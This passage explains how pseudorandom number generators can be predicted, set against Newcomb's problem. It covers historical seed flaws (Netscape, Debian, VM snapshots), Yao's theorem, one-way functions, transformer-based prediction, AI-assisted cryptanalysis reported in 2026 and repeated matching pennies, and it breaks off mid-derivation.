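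The browser also sent an unencrypted number from the same generator at the start of each connection. Goldberg and Wagner could therefore run the generator from each possible seed until they got that number, and then compute the secret key. Testing all million seeds took about 25 seconds. Without an account on the machine, an attacker faced at most 47 bits of uncertainty, although the American version of the browser supposedly had 128-bit security. Other clues, such as a recent process number in a bounced email, could reduce the uncertainty further.

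The Netscape attack found the seed after the browser had used it, by comparing guesses with output, rather than forecasting it. To forecast the seed, a predictor would have needed to know the microsecond in which the program would read the clock. Without that, it could have given only probabilities.

Debian, a version of Linux, had a worse problem. Its developers changed OpenSSL to stop warnings from a memory-checking tool, and the change disabled the part that collected randomness. According to Yilek and colleagues, when a program supplied random bytes to the generator, the altered code mixed in the number of bytes but not the bytes themselves. Almost nothing still varied except the process number, which had 32,768 possible values. Three types of processor and three ways of handling a particular file brought the total to 294,912 possible keys for each key size. An attacker could generate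 them all in hours or days and look for a match with a server's public key.

The first faulty version appeared on 17 September 2006, and Debian announced the problem on 13 May 2008 in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008). For almost twenty months, people whose computers supplied good random bytes got keys that barely depended on them. Weak keys stayed in use after the announcement. Yilek and colleagues found 751 vulnerable hosts in a survey of more than 50,000 web servers, and 30% of those vulnerable at the start were still vulnerable almost six months later. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) gives a 2013 count of 31,111 hosts with weak Debian keys for SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers. *The Debian OpenSSL bug and other Public Private Keys* (Böck, 2024) reports that hundreds of organisations' email-signing setups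 still used such keys in early 2024.

The Debian bug would have made it possible to forecast a program's random bits before the program started. Operating systems commonly assign process numbers in sequence, so a predictor that knew the machine and its latest process number could have made a good guess at the next one and computed the bits from it.

Busy servers were harder to predict, even with this bug. A typical web server ran several long-lived processes, and each connection changed the internal state of the process that handled it. An attacker who knew exactly how a process had started would still need to see every connection it had handled since then to know its current state. A chooser whose program reacts to unpredictable visitors is similarly given some protection, as long as visitors keep arriving after the prediction.

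A random number generator in a virtual machine can repeat its output even when its seed was excellent. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one, and its operator can save a snapshot of it and restart from that point. *Random numbers are hard even harder in virtual machines* explains that a snapshot includes the generator's internal state, so restoring the snapshot restores that state too. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reports cases in which the Linux generator produced exactly the same bits each time a machine resumed from the same snapshot. Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) used repeated snapshots to break encrypted web sessions and expose a server's signing key.

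| Case | What the attacker had to guess | How the attacker could check | Time required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netscape, with an account on the machine | The microsecond, 1,000,000 values | A number the browser sent unencrypted | About 25 seconds |
| Netscape, without an account | At most 47 bits, fewer with extra clues | The same number | Minutes, with extra clues |
| Debian | 294,912 keys per key size | The server's public key | Hours or days to generate every key |
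| Restored snapshot | Nothing, if no new input arrives | No check needed | One run of the copy |

Snapshots come closest to Newcomb's predictor. An operator who saves the state of the chooser's machine before the choice can run a copy, see which boxes it takes, and fill the real boxes accordingly. The operator doesn't have to find the seed or understand the program. The forecast can go wrong if the original receives different input from the copy, such as a different clock reading or a fresh bit from hardware. The chooser can make the forecast unreliable by drawing a new true random bit immediately before deciding and basing the choice on it.

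### Making the computation too long

A chooser without hardware randomness can try to make the prediction take too long. The chooser could run a generator for a million steps and use the last output instead of the first, hoping that the predictor can't finish before ten o'clock.

But a long computation may have a shortcut. The small generator returns to its starting number every sixteen steps, and a million is a multiple of sixteen, so a chooser who starts from 7 and takes a million steps ends up at 7 again. The predictor can work this out with one division. More serious generators don't repeat so soon, but a chooser who relies on delay still needs a computation that nobody can shorten.

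Even if there is no shortcut, the predictor may have a faster computer. The plan works only if the chooser can do more computation by eleven than the predictor can do by ten. A chooser with that much computing power might do better to run the predictor's program, learn the prediction, and do the opposite.

Suppose the predictor can take 1,000 steps before it must commit itself, and that either side needs two steps of its own to imitate one step of the other's program. If the chooser has the predictor's program and data, running a 1,000-step forecast takes it 2,000 steps, and choosing the opposite takes one more. To simulate all 2,001 steps, the predictor would need 4,002. The result depends on how long the chooser has:

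| Steps the chooser has, and uses | Can the predictor simulate the chooser? | Can the chooser simulate the predictor? |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Yes, in 800 steps | No |
| 1,500 | No, it would need 3,000 | No |
| 2,500 | No, it would need 5,000 | Yes, with 499 steps to spare |

The chooser doesn't necessarily need a faster machine, because it can also keep computing after the predictor has committed to a forecast. A cleverer method that takes only 100 steps wouldn't help the predictor, because the chooser could copy it and would need only 201 steps to contradict it. If the chooser runs the forecast to the end and then does the opposite, the forecast is wrong whatever method the predictor used.

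If the man in Damascus can run Death's forecast and learn which city is in the appointment book, he goes to the other one and survives for certain, whereas with a fair coin he would survive half the time. Similarly, if the buyer of boxes can compute the seller's forecast, he buys the box she expected him to leave and makes $2 every time, compared with an average of 50 cents if he uses a coin she can't predict.

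Computing the forecast is much less useful in Newcomb's problem. A chooser who always does the opposite of the forecast gets $1,001,000 if the predictor expected one-boxing, but nothing if it expected two-boxing. Once the chooser has computed the forecast, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one in either case. But a predictor can tell, without running the program, that one ending in "take both boxes whatever the forecast" will take both boxes. So the chooser gains only if a predictor that runs out of time fills the box.

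The chooser also needs the predictor's program and data, including the seed of any pseudorandom generator the predictor uses. If the predictor uses a truly random bit to choose its forecast, the chooser can learn only the odds of each forecast. In *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a lecture on free will, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarks that a chooser with a copy of the predictor's computer could defeat the predictor, but that the chooser doesn't have one.

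A reader commenting on the lecture wondered whether the chooser's own body might count as a copy, in which case the chooser should reverse whatever conclusion they reach. Like a last-minute change of mind, this fails because the predictor can foresee the reversal. To contradict the forecast, the chooser needs the finished forecast, not just their own first inclination.

Another reader, Patrick Cruce, proposed that the chooser run a randomly picked program, taking the opaque box if it stops and both boxes if it runs forever. No general method can tell which programs stop, so the predictor seems unable to foresee the choice. A third reader, Pengvado, answered that the predictor can assume the program stops and fill the box. That prediction is right if the program stops, and otherwise the chooser waits forever and never takes any boxes. A chooser who has to decide by eleven must choose even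 if the program is still running, and a predictor with enough time can simulate that too.

### Scriven's argument and the reply

In "An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior" (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even if determinism is true. He considered a person whose main aim is to prove a predictor wrong. Even if the predictor keeps its forecast secret, a person with the same data, laws and ability to calculate can work out the forecast and then do something else. Scriven concluded that nobody could reliably predict such a person, however much the predictor knew.

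David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied a year later in "Scriven on Human Unpredictability" (1966). Scriven assumed that the predictor and the person being predicted could both have enough time to finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson pointed out that the time each side needs depends on how much calculation the other does. Either side could have enough time against any given opponent, but it doesn't follow that both could have enough time against each other.

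Let P be the number of steps the predictor can take and C the number the chooser uses, and suppose each needs k steps, with k at least 1, to imitate one step of the other's program. The chooser needs at least kP + 1 steps to simulate the predictor's full computation and then do the opposite. The predictor needs at least kC steps to simulate the chooser. If both had enough steps, P would be at least k(kP + 1) = k²P + k, which is more than P, so at most one of them can finish simulating the other.

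The reply defeats Scriven's claim that the person is unpredictable in principle, since a predictor with enough extra time can foresee what they will do. But a particular predictor may not have that time. Whether it can predict the person depends on which of them can compute more before their own deadline, and a predictor that must commit first is at a disadvantage.

If each side begins by running the other's program in full, neither finishes, because the predictor simulates the chooser simulating the predictor, and so on. To answer by its deadline, one side has to stop simulating and use a default. Suppose the predictor stops after 1,000 steps and fills the box. A chooser with 2,001 steps can simulate it to that point, see the default, and take both boxes. If the chooser stops first, the predictor can see the chooser's default and act on it. The side that can simulate for longer wins, provided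 it has the other side's program.

### Legg's limit on general predictors

A predictor without the chooser's program can also try to learn from the chooser's past behaviour. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a predictor that does this well for a wide range of sequences can't be simple. His predictors are programs that guess each bit of a sequence from the bits before it. A predictor "can learn to predict" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows it unlimited computing time and data.

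The proof uses the same trick of doing the opposite. For any predictor, there is a program that computes the predictor's next guess and outputs the other bit. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 at first and afterwards guesses that the last bit will repeat. The program outputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the predictor is wrong every time. Having the predictor give a probability for each bit doesn't help, because the program can output whichever bit has the lower probability.

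Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. The opponent's program is the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails completely on some simple sequence. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more.

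Legg also showed that the predictor doesn't have to be much more complex than that. It can run all programs of up to n bits side by side and base its predictions on one whose output matches the sequence so far. To avoid waiting for programs that never produce enough output, it needs the number of programs that generate infinite sequences, which takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to store. For n = 1,000, that is 1,021 bits, plus a fixed amount for the rest of the predictor. The predictor would be short, but it would have to run up to about 2¹⁰⁰¹ other programs.

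The lower limit still applies if complexity includes the time needed for each bit, since reversing a bit takes hardly any time. But it applies only to predictors that must predict every sequence up to a certain complexity. Legg proves that for any single computable sequence there is a predictor about as simple as the program that generates it, because the predictor can just run that program. A predictor that has scanned the chooser's machine is in this position, since it needs to predict only that chooser.

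Legg's construction gives little practical help to a predictor without the seed. By his measure, even a sophisticated generator with a 256-bit seed produces a simple sequence, because the program and seed are a short description of it. A general predictor about as long as that description could learn the sequence eventually, but no bounded predictor could run all the programs it would have to try, and no one could know in advance when it would stop making mistakes. If the chooser decides only once, the predictor also has no earlier choices to learn from.

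## When a pseudorandom sequence can be told from a random one

A predictor that has neither the seed nor the internal state can use only the output it has seen. How well it predicts the rest depends on the generator and on how much the predictor can compute. Cryptographers call a generator secure if a predictor with limited computing power can guess the next bit of output barely better than chance. Nobody has proved that any generator meets this standard, and many popular ones fail it.

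### Two definitions of looking random

Let G be a generator that stretches an n-bit seed into m bits. Let A be a test, meaning any program that reads m bits and answers 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Run A on G's output for a random seed s, and then on a truly random string r of the same length. The test's advantage is the gap

|Pr[A(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[A(r) = 1]|.

Goldreich calls G a pseudorandom generator if, for every efficient test A and every positive polynomial p, this gap is below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. This property is called computational indistinguishability. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, and it may toss coins of its own. The gap has to shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n, so a tester can't overcome a small gap by repeating the test a feasible number of times.

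The other definition is about forecasting. Write the output as x₁x₂…xₘ. It is next-bit unpredictable if, for every efficient program P, every position i and every positive polynomial p,

Pr[P(x₁…xᵢ) = xᵢ₊₁] < 1/2 + 1/p(n)

once n is large enough.

Yao proved in 1982 that indistinguishability is equivalent to next-bit unpredictability, although it seems to require much more because it rules out every efficiently detectable pattern in the finished string. The theorem has a short proof.

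### Turning a test into a forecast

A predictor P that guesses bit i + 1 of a pseudorandom sequence correctly more than half the time can be turned into a test. The test runs P on the first i bits of a string and answers "yes" if the guess matches bit i + 1. On a truly random string the guess matches exactly half the time, so the test's advantage equals P's edge over chance.

Conversely, suppose the probability that A outputs 1 is higher by ε on the generator's m-bit output than on a random string. (If it is lower, we can flip A's output.) We replace the random bits with the generator's bits one at a time. Let Hᵢ be a string whose first i bits come from the generator and whose other bits are random, so H₀ is completely random and Hₘ is the generator's output. Let aᵢ be the probability that A outputs 1 on Hᵢ. Since aᵢ rises by ε in total as i goes from 0 to m, at least one of the m replacements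 must raise it by ε/m or more.

Suppose that happens when bit i + 1 is replaced. A predictor that has seen the first i bits can forecast the next one as follows:

1. Pick a candidate c for the next bit at random.
2. Fill the remaining places with random bits.
3. Run A on the whole string. If A says "yes", forecast c. Otherwise forecast the opposite bit.

If c is right, the string is an example of Hᵢ₊₁ and A says "yes" with probability aᵢ₊₁. Let w be the probability of a "yes" if c is wrong. Since c is right half the time, aᵢ is the average of aᵢ₊₁ and w. The forecast succeeds with probability ½aᵢ₊₁ + ½(1 − w), which simplifies to

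1/2 + (aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ).

The predictor's edge is therefore at least ε/m.

The small generator 5x + 3 gives an example of Yao's method. The earlier test checks whether the second half of a 32-bit sequence repeats the first. If the first 30 bits come from the generator and the last two are random, the last two complete the repetition a quarter of the time, so a₃₀ is 1/4. Similarly, a₃₁ is 1/2 and a₃₂ is 1. The method therefore predicts the 31st bit correctly with probability 3/4 and the 32nd with certainty. Someone who understood the test could predict every bit from the 17th onwards by copying the first half, but Yao's method doesn't require knowing why the test works.

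Dividing by m can leave a very small advantage. A test with a 1% advantage on 512-bit strings guarantees only a predictor that is right about 50.002% of the time. In Newcomb's problem, that advantage is too small to change the predictor's best guess, even if the chooser two-boxes with probability 0.499. A chooser who plays once can therefore manage with a generator whose output can be distinguished from random bits.

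The output of RC4, a generator Ron Rivest invented in 1987, can be told from a random sequence. Boaz Barak's lecture notes *Pseudorandomness* mention a flaw that Mantin and Shamir discovered near the start of the output. The second byte, a number from 0 to 255, is zero about once in 128 runs, when it should be zero once in 256. A tester with a few thousand runs can detect this easily. But if the chooser takes both boxes when that byte is below 64, the flaw only raises the chance of two-boxing from 25% to about 25.3%, and the predictor still fills the box. RC4 has other weaknesses, and Barak reports that cryptographers no longer consider it secure.

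The loss from replacing bits one at a time is also a problem for researchers who want generators with very short seeds. *Pseudorandomness Beating the Hybrid Argument for Insensitive Algorithms* (Doron, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this loss for programs that usually still give the correct answer when one random bit is changed. The result is about removing randomness from such programs and does not change Yao's theorem.

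### The whole game as a test

Indistinguishability also protects a chooser who uses the random bits in a complicated way, as long as the chooser's program and the predictor are both efficient. Together they can serve as a test of a string of bits. The chooser uses the string to make a choice, the predictor forecasts that choice, and the test outputs "yes" if the forecast is correct. If the predictor did noticeably better against pseudorandom bits than against truly random ones, this test would distinguish the two, and the generator wouldn't be secure.

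Goldreich proves a general version of this for efficient programs that use random bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to quicksort, a sorting method that can use random choices. If secure generators exist, quicksort must run nearly as fast with pseudorandom numbers as with truly random ones.

A secure generator with a secret random seed is practically as good as a quantum coin against any computationally bounded predictor. The claim in "Cheating Omega" that a computer algorithm isn't good enough must then be about a predictor that knows something about the seed or can do more computation than the definition of a secure generator allows.

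### What an unbounded predictor can do

With unlimited computation, a predictor can distinguish any generator's output from a random string if the output is longer than the seed. A 256-bit seed has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so a generator can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2⁵¹² possible 512-bit strings. The predictor runs the generator from every seed and checks whether any seed produces the string. The generator's own output always passes. A truly random string passes with probability at most 2²⁵⁶/2⁵¹² = 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸.

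Barak gives the same argument for a generator that adds only one bit to its seed. A random string then passes at most half the time, which is still a large gap. No generator design can prevent this, so the definition has to limit the tester to efficient programs.

The same search lets an unbounded predictor forecast later bits. If the generator is good, each output bit rules out about half of the remaining seeds. After 276 bits, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about one in a million, and the predictor can compute the rest of the sequence. The more often a chooser plays, the sooner it reveals that many bits.

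Before the chooser has produced any output, searching the seeds gives only the odds of each possible output, as it did for the small generator. An unbounded predictor could calculate the exact share of seeds that make the first bit a 1. For a generator that behaves like a randomly chosen function, that share would typically differ from one half by about 2⁻¹²⁹, far too little to matter.

### The price of the search

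A predictor made of ordinary matter uses energy to compute. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, slightly warmer than empty space, this minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. A search that erases one bit for each of the 2²⁵⁶ seeds therefore needs at least 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules, roughly the mass-energy of 19 million suns.

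A galaxy contains more energy than that, so a predictor with enough resources might still try. A 512-bit seed would require about 4 × 10¹³¹ joules, while all the ordinary matter in the observable universe contains only about 10⁷⁰ joules.

But Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, which a computer doesn't have to do. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can carry out any computation reversibly, undoing its intermediate steps after it has the answer. A reversible search could in principle use far less energy, but it would still take time. A trillion machines each testing a trillion seeds per second would need about 4 × 10⁴⁵ years to try every 256-bit seed, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

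A quantum computer can shorten the search with Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm, which finds a seed that matches the observed output in about the square root of the usual number of trials. A 256-bit seed would take roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, each of which runs the generator once. At a billion steps per second, one machine would need about 8 × 10²¹ years. Extra machines help less than in an ordinary search, because a hundred of them make the quantum search only ten times faster. A trillion machines would still need about 8 × 10¹⁵ years.

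The square root matters much more for shorter seeds. With a 128-bit seed, a million such machines would finish in less than six months, so a chooser who expects a predictor with large quantum computers should use a 256-bit seed.

Grover's algorithm searches for the seed without using the generator's internal structure. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm uses the structure of two particular problems, factoring large numbers and finding discrete logarithms (recovering a secret exponent from a known number and the remainder left when that number is raised to the exponent and divided by another known number). A large quantum computer could solve both in a feasible time. Anyone with such a computer could then predict the output of Dual_EC_DRBG by calculating the designer's secret number d from the published points P and Q.

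Other generators that rest on these problems release only one bit per step, so solving the problem doesn't immediately reveal the hidden number. But the argument for their security assumes that the problem is hard, which isn't true for a predictor that can run Shor's algorithm.

Nobody has yet built a large enough quantum computer. Metz, in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, reports that expert estimates of when one will be built range from before the end of the decade to never.

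### One-way functions

All these estimates of computing effort assume that the predictor has to search for the seed. They would not apply if it could efficiently compute the seed from the output, so a secure generator needs a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. More precisely, any efficient program that is given f(x), for a random x, must have only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces f(x). Goldreich lists factoring, discrete logarithms and the decoding of random linear codes as popular sources of candidates. The first two would not work against a quantum predictor, because Shor's algorithm solves both efficiently.

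Inverting f may be infeasible even if some bits of x are easy to guess. The generator therefore releases a "hard-core" bit b(x), which no efficient program can guess from f(x) much better than by tossing a coin. Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a way to get one from any one-way function. Their construction publishes a random selection of positions along with f(x), and sets the hard-core bit to 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in those positions.

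Blum and Micali's construction starts from a secret number x₀ and repeatedly applies a one-way function f that never sends two inputs to the same output, giving x₁ = f(x₀), x₂ = f(x₁) and so on. The generator outputs the hard-core bit b of each number. If someone could guess b(x₀) from the later bits b(x₁), b(x₂) and so on, they could also guess it from x₁ alone, because x₁ is enough to compute all the later bits. That would contradict the definition of a hard-core bit.

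This argument shows only that nobody can predict the sequence backwards, but Newcomb's predictor has to predict it forwards. By Yao's theorem, a sequence that is unpredictable in one direction is indistinguishable from a random one. A random sequence is unpredictable in both directions, so this sequence can't be predicted forwards either.

More complicated constructions work for every one-way function, so secure generators exist if one-way functions do. The converse is also true, because a secure generator that doubles the length of its seed is itself a one-way function. If an efficient program could usually recover a seed from the generator's output, it could tell that output from random strings by trying to find a seed for each string and checking the answer.

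### What would follow if P = NP

No one has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a program can confirm a yes answer in polynomial time if it is given a solution.

Deciding whether any seed produces a given string is a problem in NP, because running the generator once is enough to check a proposed seed. If P equals NP, the problem can also be solved efficiently without a proposed seed, so an efficient test can replace Barak's search through every seed.

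The same method would recover the seed, one bit at a time. For example, the small generator's first four bits are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The predictor first checks whether any seed starting with 0 could have produced them, and finds that one could. It then checks 00, 010 and 0110 in turn and rules out each, so the seed must be 0111, which is 7. This takes four checks instead of a search through sixteen seeds, and 256 checks would be enough for a 256-bit seed.

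A proof that P equals NP might not lead to a practical attack, since an algorithm with a running time of n¹⁰⁰ is polynomial but far too slow to use. A proof that P differs from NP wouldn't be enough to show that generators are secure. It would show that some problems in NP have hard cases, but a generator needs a problem that is hard for almost every randomly chosen seed.

A related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, may already have failed. Under this hypothesis, deciding whether certain logical formulas can be true takes exponential time in the worst case. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, refers in a footnote to OpenAI's refutation of it. Even if the refutation is correct, it doesn't prove that P equals NP, because many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. CIRG describes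 the attacks built on the refutation as only slightly subexponential.

The definitions also don't cover any particular seed length, since they apply only "once n is large enough". A chooser trusts a real generator with a 256-bit seed mostly because skilled people have tried and failed to break it.

### Generators that fail

A long seed doesn't protect a generator whose arithmetic is easy to reverse. Suppose the chooser hides the 5 and the 3 of the small generator, so the predictor knows only that the rule is ax + c modulo 16, and the predictor sees the whole numbers 7, 6 and 1. Then 7a + c leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 16, and 6a + c leaves a remainder of 1. Subtracting the second from the first gives a = 5, so c must be 3. The predictor can work out the rule from these three numbers without searching all 256 possible rules.

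Generators of this kind are called linear congruential generators. Barak explains that all linear generators can be broken by Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving several equations at once. If the predictor knows the rule, each output gives it an equation in the unknown seed. After enough outputs, it can solve for the seed, or at least predict some of the later outputs. Hiding the lowest digits of each number makes the equations less direct, but Barak notes that more advanced methods still break these generators.

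The Mersenne Twister, which *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) lists among the most commonly used generators, has the same weakness on a larger scale. Its state consists of 624 numbers of 32 bits each. Each output is one of these numbers, scrambled in a way that anyone can reverse. A predictor that sees 624 outputs in a row can unscramble them to recover the whole state, then compute every later output.

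When a chooser reveals only one bit from each output, a predictor can still recover the state from about 20,000 of those bits by Gaussian elimination, because each one is a linear combination of the bits in the state. A laptop can do this even though the state is almost eighty times as long as a 256-bit seed.

Such generators can still do well on statistical tests. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, cite the finding that a linear congruential generator with 88 bits of state passes BigCrush, a demanding collection of tests. BigCrush is fixed, but a secure generator must by definition pass every efficient test, including one designed around its own rule. For the same reason, passing a fixed collection of tests can't show that a sequence came from a quantum device.

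### Predictors that learn from examples

A predictor that isn't given the rule might learn to recognise it. Tao and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next number in a linear congruential sequence from the numbers before it. The test sequences used multipliers and increments that were absent from the training data, so the models couldn't succeed by memorising rules from training.

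When the modulus was the same in training and testing, a one-layer model could learn sequences with modulus 2,048. Two-layer models reached 100% accuracy at moduli up to 2³², about 4.3 billion. The number of preceding terms they needed grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus sixteen times larger required about twice as many terms.

The researchers also worked out much of the models' method. When the modulus is a power of two, the last binary digit of the numbers repeats every two steps, the last two digits every four, the last three every eight, and so on. The small generator's run of 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 alternates between odd and even, and its remainders after division by 4 are 3, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1. The models looked back a number of steps equal to the largest available power of two, copied the digits that had to repeat, and used other earlier terms to predict the rest.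 Their accuracy therefore jumped at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th positions and at each later power of two.

Sequences with unfamiliar moduli were harder to predict. The models needed at least three layers, and the largest modulus they handled was 2¹⁶. They estimated the modulus from the largest number in their input so far.

In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) went on to study permuted congruential generators, which hide a linear congruential sequence and scramble each number with shifts and rotations before releasing part of it. The table gives some of their results, including one for a simpler generator that, like the small generator, releases only the top bit of each number.

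| Generator | Hidden state | Outputs seen | Accuracy on the next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambled, top bit only | 16 bits | About 256 | 95% |
| Scrambled, a separate model for each type | 16 bits | 128 | Nearly 100% |
| Scrambled, one model for all types | 16 bits | 512 | Over 90% |
| Scrambled, one type | 22 bits | About 1,000 | 90% |

These states are so small that a conventional program given the rule could search all of them in a moment. The models' achievement was predicting the sequences without being given the multiplier or the increment.

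For generators with states of 20 bits or more, training from scratch failed within the available budget, so the researchers had to start from models already trained on smaller generators. The number of outputs a model needed grew as half the square root of the modulus. NumPy, a popular library for scientific computing, uses a generator of this family with a 128-bit state. If the trend continued that far, which nobody has tested, a model would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs.

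An attack by Bouillaguet and colleagues, which Tao and Barkeshli describe, does far better against that generator. It recovers the state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time. The attacker must know the multiplier and the scrambling rule, but a predictor that has read the generator's code would know both. Learning is therefore mainly useful to a predictor without access to the code.

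*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that a transformer can carry out the steps of both a linear congruential generator and the Mersenne Twister, so it could continue a sequence from a known internal state. The proof doesn't show that training would enable a transformer to recover an unknown state.

The definition of a secure generator also covers trained networks, since a network is a program. The version in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* is "non-uniform", which means that the tester may start with helpful data prepared in advance, however long the preparation took. A network's trained weights count as such data. If a network of feasible size could predict a generator's output noticeably better than chance, and kept doing so as the seed grew, the generator would not be secure.

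### AI attacks on cryptography by late 2026

Tao and Barkeshli left cryptographic generators to future work. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a learned predictor breaking such a generator. AI systems have instead contributed to attacks on cryptography by doing mathematical research on the algorithms.

The most relevant work concerns AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES also makes a good pseudorandom generator. The generator encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on under a secret key, which serves as the seed, and outputs the results.

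In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a better attack on a weakened version of AES, found with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The weakened version scrambles its input in seven rounds, while full AES with a 128-bit key uses ten. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier one it builds on, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), but still impractical. It also requires the attacker to choose an enormous number of inputs for encryption, which a predictor that only watches a chooser's generator can't do.

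The cryptographer JP Aumasson, in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), suggests that the more important result may be that the model found no stronger attack, and none on the full ten rounds. One failed search by one model is limited evidence, but it adds to more than two decades of failed attempts by human researchers.

The model's attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, was more damaging. Aumasson reports that it lowered the estimated security of one version from 128 bits to at most 108. HAWK is a new design, and it isn't a random number generator.

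Meta's researchers looked for a way to distinguish random bits from the output of AEGIS-128L, a cipher built from AES rounds. EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026) reports that, with the help of AI models, they found a statistical test that works after four rounds, twice as many as the previous published result. The test needs 65,536 encryptions. It also assumes that the attacker can choose the nonce, a number meant to be used only once, and real systems don't normally let an attacker do that. The full cipher uses ten rounds and withstood all 17 of the attack strategies the researchers tried, according to IT Masters Mag's *Meta analiza AEGIS-128L con AI sin romper su cifrado*.

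Anthropic's findings of November 2026 concern lattice problems, one of the main alternatives to factoring and discrete logarithms in cryptography. One such problem adds small random errors to a system of linear equations, so Gaussian elimination fails. CIRG reports that Anthropic found a quantum attack on some lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. The attack's running time is about n raised to a power proportional to log n when one other measure of the problem's size is fixed. This running time grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected.

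For the versions in current US standards, however, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, so the older attacks take less computation. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Someone designing a generator to resist Shor's algorithm therefore has some reason to prefer unstructured lattices, although they are less efficient.

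Metz reports that nobody has broken 2048-bit RSA, a widely used system that relies on the difficulty of factoring. Before the details came out, a rumour had spread that AI had done so.

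## How many rounds a seed lasts in repeated play

The predictor has no earlier output to work from when a chooser decides only once, but each round played with the same generator reveals a little more about the seed. How long the seed remains useful depends on its length, the predictor's computing power, and whether the predictor knows the program.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the simplest game in which a player needs to be unpredictable. The predictor and the chooser each show one side of a coin at the same time. The predictor wins a penny from the chooser if the sides match and loses one to the chooser if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss.

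If the chooser shows heads with probability p, a predictor who shows heads wins p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 pennies on average, and a predictor who shows tails wins 1 − 2p. One of these is positive unless p is one half. The chooser can exploit any bias in the predictor's coin in the same way, so the only equilibrium is for both to play heads and tails with equal probability, and both then win nothing on average. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the chooser has no safe option.

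Equilibrium play requires a new fair toss in every round, so each player needs n true random bits for n rounds. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) examines what happens when a player has fewer.

### A predictor that lists every seed

Suppose the chooser has a k-bit seed and the predictor knows the chooser's program but not the seed. If the predictor has unlimited computing power, it can play like this:

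1. List all 2ᵏ possible seeds.
2. Work out which side each seed on the list would show next, and bet on the side that most of them show.
3. After seeing the chooser's coin, strike out every seed that would have shown the other side.

The method still works if the chooser's program reacts to the predictor's earlier moves, because the predictor knows those moves too.

The small generator 5x + 3 has sixteen seeds. A bit of 1 means heads and 0 means tails. The chooser starts from 7, and the predictor bets on tails if the seeds are evenly split.

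| Round | Seeds showing tails | Seeds showing heads | Predictor's bet | Chooser's coin | Seeds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | Tails | Tails | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Tails | Tails | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Tails | Heads | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Tails | Heads | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | Heads | Heads | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | Tails | Tails | 1 |

The predictor loses rounds 3 and 4 and wins every other round, however long the game goes on.

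Each wrong bet rules out at least half the seeds on the predictor's list, but never the true seed. A list of 2ᵏ seeds can be halved only k times before one seed is left, so the predictor makes at most k wrong bets. With a 256-bit seed, that is at most 256 wrong bets, even in a game of a billion rounds.

### The average payoff

The predictor usually does better than this worst case. To show by how much, Budinich and Fortnow keep track of the predictor's winnings and its knowledge of the seed together. Their score is

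(pennies won so far) − log₂(number of seeds on the list).

The score starts at −k, because the list has 2ᵏ seeds and the predictor hasn't won anything yet.

Let p be the share of seeds on the list that agree with the majority in a given round. The chooser picked the seed at random, so the bet is right with probability p, and the predictor's average winnings in that round are 2p − 1. If the bet is right, the list shrinks to a fraction p of its size, and the logarithm changes by log₂ p. If the bet is wrong, the list shrinks to a fraction 1 − p, and the logarithm changes by log₂(1 − p). On average, the logarithm therefore falls by

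H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

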